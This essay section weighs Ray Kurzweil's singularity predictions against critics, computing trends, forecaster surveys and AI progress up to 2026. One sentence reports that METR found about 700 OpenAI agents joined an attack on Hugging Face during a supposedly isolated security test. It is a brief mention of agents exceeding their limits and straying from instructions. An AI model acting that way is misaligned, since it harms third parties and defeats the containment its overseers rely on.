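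Aaronson's most important reason came from his own field, where people can often state a problem perfectly and know what would count as a solution, but still have no idea how to find one. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of their predecessors could not have said how far away the proof was. He therefore preferred to work on easier questions that someone would have to answer first. He added that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one.

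Aaronson also gave some weight to the Doomsday Argument, a way of reasoning about humanity's future from our place in the sequence of all people who will ever live. If each generation is twice as large as the last until a civilisation destroys itself, about half of all its people live in the final generation and seven-eighths in the last three. Most people who observe rapid growth would then be living shortly before a catastrophe. He treated this only as a check on optimism. One reader objected that the same reasoning would make it astonishing that anyone is conscious at all, since unconscious things vastly outnumber conscious ones.

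Aaronson said that if he had to guess, human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this contradicted Aaronson's main point, that nobody can tell how far away a breakthrough is. He recalled that powered flight had looked fifty years away or impossible when it was only five years away. Yudkowsky was right, and his objection applies equally to Kurzweil's claim that human-level AI is close.

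Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, had friends in the singularity movement and criticised it on his blog in 2011. He agreed that computers help to design better computers, as they have since the first compilers, and that growth might be faster than exponential for a time. But computing needs matter, and even a civilisation that spread at the speed of light could reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time. After a thousand years, it would need another 260 to double the matter within its reach. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so it can't continue under those conditions.

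This is correct, but one of Szabo's readers pointed to Lloyd's limits, which are so remote that computers could double in power many times before the limits mattered.

Szabo's economic objection was more original. Machines took over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting, and each task had its own burst of rapid growth. He expected the pattern to continue because a machine built for one job should do it better than a general-purpose machine, just as specialised workers outcompete people who try to do everything. Language models are evidence against this prediction. A single model now translates, writes programs and answers legal questions, often better than earlier specialised software.

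Szabo's argument about how machines learn was stronger. A program that evolves electronic circuits needs an accurate simulation to test each design, and most of the real world is hard to simulate. By Szabo's count, John Koza had produced only about twenty useful inventions in some twenty years of genetic programming, largely in the kinds of electronics that computers simulate well. Szabo expected progress to be fast where good simulations exist and slow elsewhere. AI systems still seem to improve fastest at tasks whose results can be checked quickly.

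### Trends since 2005

Some of the trends that Kurzweil relied on have continued and others have not.

| Trend | Pace | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in a leading processor | Doubling about every two years | Has roughly held, with larger and dearer chips |
| Clock speed | Doubled about every two years in the 1990s | Stalled around 2005 |
| Computing per dollar, Kurzweil's best machines | Doubling every 16 months or so | Slower than his forecast of a year or less |
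| Computing per dollar, graphics processors | Doubling every 2.5 years, 2006 to 2021 | Much slower than his forecast |
| Computing used to train leading AI models | Four to five times more each year since about 2010 | Faster than any of the others |

Intel's Pentium D of 2005 had 230 million transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion. That is one doubling every two years, as Moore predicted. But the Blackwell processor consists of two very large chips joined together and costs tens of thousands of dollars, while the Pentium cost a few hundred.

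Clock speed, however, has not kept doubling. Kurzweil's yearly doubling assumed that transistors would get faster as well as more numerous. Until about 2005, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without producing much more heat, but then this stopped working. The fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2005 and run at about 6 gigahertz today. If speed had kept doubling every two years, they would now run at more than 5,000 gigahertz.

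Engineers made up for part of this by building processors that do many calculations at once. The research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors and found that computing per dollar doubled every two and a half years, which would be about a 150-fold gain between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil's figure for roughly the same period is 11,200-fold. Much of the difference is probably because his recent machines are Google's specialised AI chips, which do simpler and less precise arithmetic than the general-purpose processors he compares them with. The comparison is fair for training neural networks, which don't need the precision, but less fair as a measure of computing in general.

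The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI's researchers found that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and has since grown four- or fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months. Better chips explain only part of this growth. If computing per dollar improves by about a third each year and training compute grows fourfold, then higher spending and better use of the chips must account for the remaining factor of three.

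Spending can't grow like that for long. Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. If that cost tripled every year, a single training run would cost more than the world economy's annual output by 2036. Either the growth in training compute slows before then, or chips must improve much faster than they have been.

### From computing power to a singularity

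Suppose that computing power did keep growing at a steady percentage. That would not be enough for a singularity, because computing power is an input, and people care about what machines can do with it. Szabo thought that machine learning usually follows a logarithmic curve. He noticed that a simple chatbot called Eliza had fooled some people in the 1960s, and that four decades of much faster hardware had not made later chatbots much more convincing. If ability S depends on computing power C as

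S = a log C, and C = C₀e^(gt),

then S = a log C₀ + agt, taking natural logarithms. Ability rises in a straight line, by the same amount every year, although computing power grows exponentially.

He was wrong about where chatbots would end up, but the logarithmic relationship he proposed has held up fairly well. On the index that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about the same number of points, so exponential progress in efficiency produces steady progress on the index. A few more points may still separate a model that helps an engineer from one that replaces her, and the benchmark scale is a human choice. But the index can keep rising in a straight line without ever reaching a singularity.

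One of Aaronson's readers complained that Kurzweil predicts a singularity from exponential curves, which never reach infinity. Aaronson answered that a singularity requires civilisation to go through repeated bursts of exponential growth, each shorter than the last. If each burst takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take twice as long as the first, by the same sum that leads to 1540 and 2040. If the bursts didn't get shorter, they would follow one another at regular intervals.

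The record since 2005 does not show doubling times continually shrinking. The doubling time for training compute fell sharply around 2010, when companies began to spend heavily on neural networks, then stayed roughly constant. Even Kurzweil's figures show that the doubling time for computing per dollar has lengthened since 2000.

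## How the predictions have turned out

Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. He also made well over a hundred predictions about how people would use their computers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and readers can now check his predictions for the first two of those years. The sceptics made fewer forecasts and dated hardly any of them, so their forecasts are harder to check.

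### Marking the forecasts for 2009 and 2019

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 forecasts for 2009 from one of his books. He judged 115 of them correct by the end of that year, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, the figure he and his admirers usually quote. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces another of his counts, in which he credited himself with 102 of 108 forecasts from the same book, or 94 percent. He told Fortune (2017) that one of his misses was predicting self-driving cars by 2009.

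Kurzweil calls a forecast "essentially correct" when he expected it to come true within a year or two. He defends this with a story from his film, in which a program called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor would then win their bet, but Kurzweil says his own vision of the future would have been the better one, because he thinks Kapor believes a machine is centuries away from passing the test.

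When a quantity grows exponentially, a forecast that is only a few years off can be far off in the amount. Kurzweil had forecast that the top supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. The fastest computer at the end of that year performed just under 1.8 quadrillion, less than a tenth of his figure. He excused the miss by pointing to an IBM machine due in 2012, which is a fair reply only to someone who expects to wait centuries.

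For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to mark them. Nine volunteers each received the statements in a different random order and marked as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. They made 531 assessments, about three per statement. In a companion post with the same title, Armstrong gave the forecasts until 2011 to come true and told the volunteers not to penalise a statement for being obvious. He also told them to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it.

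The volunteers marked 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A separate group, who chose which statements to mark, rated 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 assessors. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the assessors marked 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

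The software engineer Dan Luu gave the lowest score. He graded 59 forecasts from a list on Wikipedia, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and found 4 correct, or 7 percent. Including some doubtful cases changed the score to 7 out of 62. He chose that list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86 percent figure.

The table gives four forecasts in Kurzweil's words. The generous verdicts on the screens and the dozen computers are his own.

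| Forecast | Year | Generous reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable computers "dramatically lighter and thinner" than ten years before | 2009 | True | True |
| Computers with sharp screens "range from rings and pins and credit cards" up to thin books | 2009 | Nearly true, because some music players were not much larger than a credit card | False, because hardly anyone had one in a ring or a pin |
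| People have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies" | 2009 | Nearly true, counting phones, headsets, printers and soon every processor core | False, because few people would count that way |
| "The all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing" | 2019 | False | False |

The clear success, the prediction that laptops would get lighter, is also the least surprising, since few people in 1999 would have doubted it. Kurzweil notes that a typical laptop weighed about seven pounds in the late 1990s and that a light one weighed about two and a half in 2010. The clear failure is one of his many forecasts about virtual reality, which was judged false by every volunteer who marked it.

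Luu marked a forecast wrong if any part of it was wrong. He therefore gave Kurzweil no credit for predicting that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, even though neural networks were widely used by then. Wikipedia's editors had also merged forecasts that were separate in the book. The volunteers gave one of their highest marks to the forecast that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption and that privacy would still be a major political issue. Wikipedia's list combined this with the claim that cameras would record everything in public places and workplaces permanently, so Luu marked the whole item wrong.

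Splitting forecasts up has the opposite effect. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys in 2009, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though nobody had built the intelligent roads.

Luu also objects to Armstrong's adding up everyone's marks. He calculates that only 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 had an average mark that rounded to "true". But only 32 had an average of at least 4.5, which rounds to "false", so Luu's averaging leaves two-thirds of them in between. An average can land at either end of the scale only if nearly everyone agrees, so it measures agreement as much as accuracy.

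Some readers were kinder. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* found Kurzweil's marks "essentially sound", and its author had given his own team's forecasts a similar score. But Alex Knapp of Forbes thought most of the forecasts for 2009 were wrong. The New Atlantis, discussing Knapp's review, singled out the prediction that computing would bring "continued economic expansion" in 2009, the year of the worst recession since the 1930s.

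The volunteers' 42 percent is probably the fairest figure for 2009, but it's hard to say how good a success rate that is, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 which of the statements they believed. Many of the forecasts also depend on one another, since a dozen predictions about faster chips will tend to succeed or fail together.

One of Armstrong's readers noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Phones that transcribe speech and translate conversations arrived, though later than he predicted, while chips made of carbon nanotubes did not. Holland and Lanier would have expected his hardware predictions to do better than his software ones.

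### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil is keeping to his dates of 2029 and 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). His bet with Kapor is the clearest test. Three judges will each hold two-hour typed conversations with the program and with each of three people. The program must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rate it about as human as most of those people.

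A program has already passed a shorter test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Fooling a suspicious expert for two hours is much harder, but Kurzweil could well win his bet. A win would mean less than either man expected when they made the bet in 2002, because language models learned to hold a convincing conversation before they could do many ordinary jobs reliably.

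Current systems are far better than most people at some difficult work. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of its research-level problems. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

AI systems do less well when nobody has defined the problem for them. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents had done all the engineering needed to investigate two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Astra scored about 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover and which people can solve completely. It scored 99.9 percent with memory tools that OpenAI had designed, so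 the gap with people may not last. AI systems also stray from their instructions. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during what was meant to be an isolated security test. No robot can yet do the housework in a house it hasn't seen before, although Kurzweil had expected reliable household robots everywhere by 2019.

Forecasters disagree about human-level AI by decades, largely because they use the phrase for different things.

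| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a typed Turing test, does well in a school mathematics exam and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
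| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, same study | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

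Metaculus is a public forecasting website, and superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered before any of the systems described above existed. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably take over every occupation, yet the researchers put the two events 69 years apart. Their answers therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded.

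The institute's experts expect human-level AI later than their median date of 2050 suggests. They give an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists, and the median applies only if that happens. This implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

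Sceptics sometimes dismiss such surveys because a 2012 study by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were indistinguishable from non-experts'. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. The correction removes one reason to ignore experts' predictions but doesn't show that they are accurate.

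Kurzweil's date of 2029 is earlier than most specialists expect, but it falls between the two Metaculus dates. In 2006 almost no one else took such a date seriously.

### Longer lives, nanobots and uploading

The biological forecasts have been much less accurate. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine would be "adding more than a year every year within ten years". He meant remaining life expectancy, so a healthy person would have at least as many years left at 75 as at 65. An American aged 65 in 2011 could expect to live about 19 more years, but ten years later, at 75, could expect about 12.

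Luu found that Kurzweil's starting figure for the current annual gain in life expectancy, almost half a year, was too high. The gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had also forecast in 1999 that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year.

By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the year in which medicine would overtake ageing from 2011 to 2029. Correio do Estado's *Cientista prevê que humanos poderão parar de envelhecer a partir de 2032* gives his date as 2032 and describes it as a hypothesis rather than a result. Luu complained that the date was receding by more than a year each year. That was true up to 2016, when the date had moved 18 years over a 15-year period, but it has moved only about three years in the ten years since.

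Kurzweil expected faster progress because he thought medicine had become an information technology. He pointed out that the cost of reading DNA had halved every year. But even with cheap DNA sequencing, researchers still have to find a drug that works and test it on people for years. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though the tools had improved enormously.

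Brain implants have made real progress in restoring abilities that patients have lost, but not towards merging people with machines. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* reports that people with paralysis used an experimental implant in 2026 to control a digital figure's speech and gestures at the same time. Nobody has built a nanobot that can travel through the brain to make a healthy person cleverer, and Kurzweil's original date for workable nanobots is about four years away.

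Uploading is even further off. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A year later others published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, roughly 1/500 of the whole. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of the chemistry that a working copy would need.

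Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* describes something easier that Kurzweil now predicts for the end of this decade: "You 2", a simulation of a particular person that software builds from messages, photographs and videos. Language models can already do a rough version of this. But a program that learns to sound like someone from her emails doesn't copy her brain, so even people who think a perfect copy would be the same person have no reason to think she would survive as You 2.

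### How the sceptics have done

No singularity has occurred, so none of the doubters has yet been proved wrong on the main question. But many of their forecasts could not have been confirmed by now. The AI@50 respondents who said that computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence can't be proved right until 2056, and a forecast of "never" can be disproved but not confirmed.

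The AAAI panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, and so far neither has happened. It deserves little credit, because it gave no dates or probabilities. The panel was calm because the field was progressing slowly and gracefully, which is no longer true. Both chairs signed a 2015 open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. By then many of their colleagues had changed their minds too, as Selman had observed.

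Szabo's forecast that specialised machines would keep beating general ones was more specific and has done worse. Aaronson's guess that the Singularity is many centuries away could still be right, but he no longer acts as if he believes it. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

The optimists' predictions look no better by this standard. The dates that Good and Yudkowsky gave have passed, and so has the thirty-year period that Vinge gave, though his outer limit was 2030.

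Hofstadter's change of mind was the most striking. In a 2007 interview he compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could tell what was worth eating. In 2022 he was still making fun of the language model GPT-3, which had given a date when a friend of his asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. In June 2023 he said on a podcast that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought that machines could match people in principle, but had expected it to take so long that he needn't worry. Now he feared that they would soon be as far beyond us as we are beyond cockroaches.

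Hofstadter changed his mind because of what the new programs could do, not because of Kurzweil's graphs. He still didn't admire them, and a month later he published an attack on GPT-4's attempt to imitate his prose. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks had helped make these systems possible, also said in 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away and no longer did. Neither man can say when it will arrive. But both understood the subject and had no wish to be wrong about it, so their surprise is evidence that progress was much faster than informed people expected.

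### Who is still sceptical in 2026

Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks alongside Hinton, says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a model of how the physical world behaves, which it can't get from text alone. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra has human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable when a problem differs from the examples they learned from. Both men think machines could eventually reach the human level by other methods, so they disagree with Kurzweil mainly about how and when it will happen.

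Brooks made his doubts testable by publishing a list of predictions about technology on 1 January 2018. He gave each one a date before which he thought it wouldn't happen, a date by which he thought it would, or the label "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. For example, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He has scored his predictions publicly since then.

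In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) offers a different reason for doubt. He compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away, and reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil. The part he considers most relevant today is about how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If the price halves and they buy twice as much, total spending stays the same. Kurzweil's double exponential depends on rising spending, so people would have to more than double their purchases every time the price halves. AI companies have lately increased their purchases by much more than that, but they can't keep doing so for long.

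### What a correct date would prove

If a machine does reach the human level in 2029, Kurzweil's thirty-year forecast would be remarkable, and people would be right to take him more seriously. How much more depends on how likely the event was if his theory is wrong. If the event had a 90 percent chance with his theory right and a 30 percent chance with it wrong, success would triple the odds in favour of the theory. A reader who had thought the theory had one chance in ten of being right would then give it one in four.

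Judging Kurzweil's forecast by its date alone may be too generous, because he also predicted how human-level AI would arrive. The price of computing has fallen more slowly than he forecast, and AI companies have not developed their software by copying the brain, as he thought they would. If language models reach human level by the date he predicted, two of the steps that led him to that date will still have been wrong.

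A wrong date also proves little about an argument that doesn't depend on one. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear in the twentieth century, but his five steps are as strong or weak as they were in 1965, because none of them includes a year. If the machine arrives in 2033, Kurzweil will say that he was essentially correct, but someone who had told him in 1999 that it would take until 2037 could say the same.
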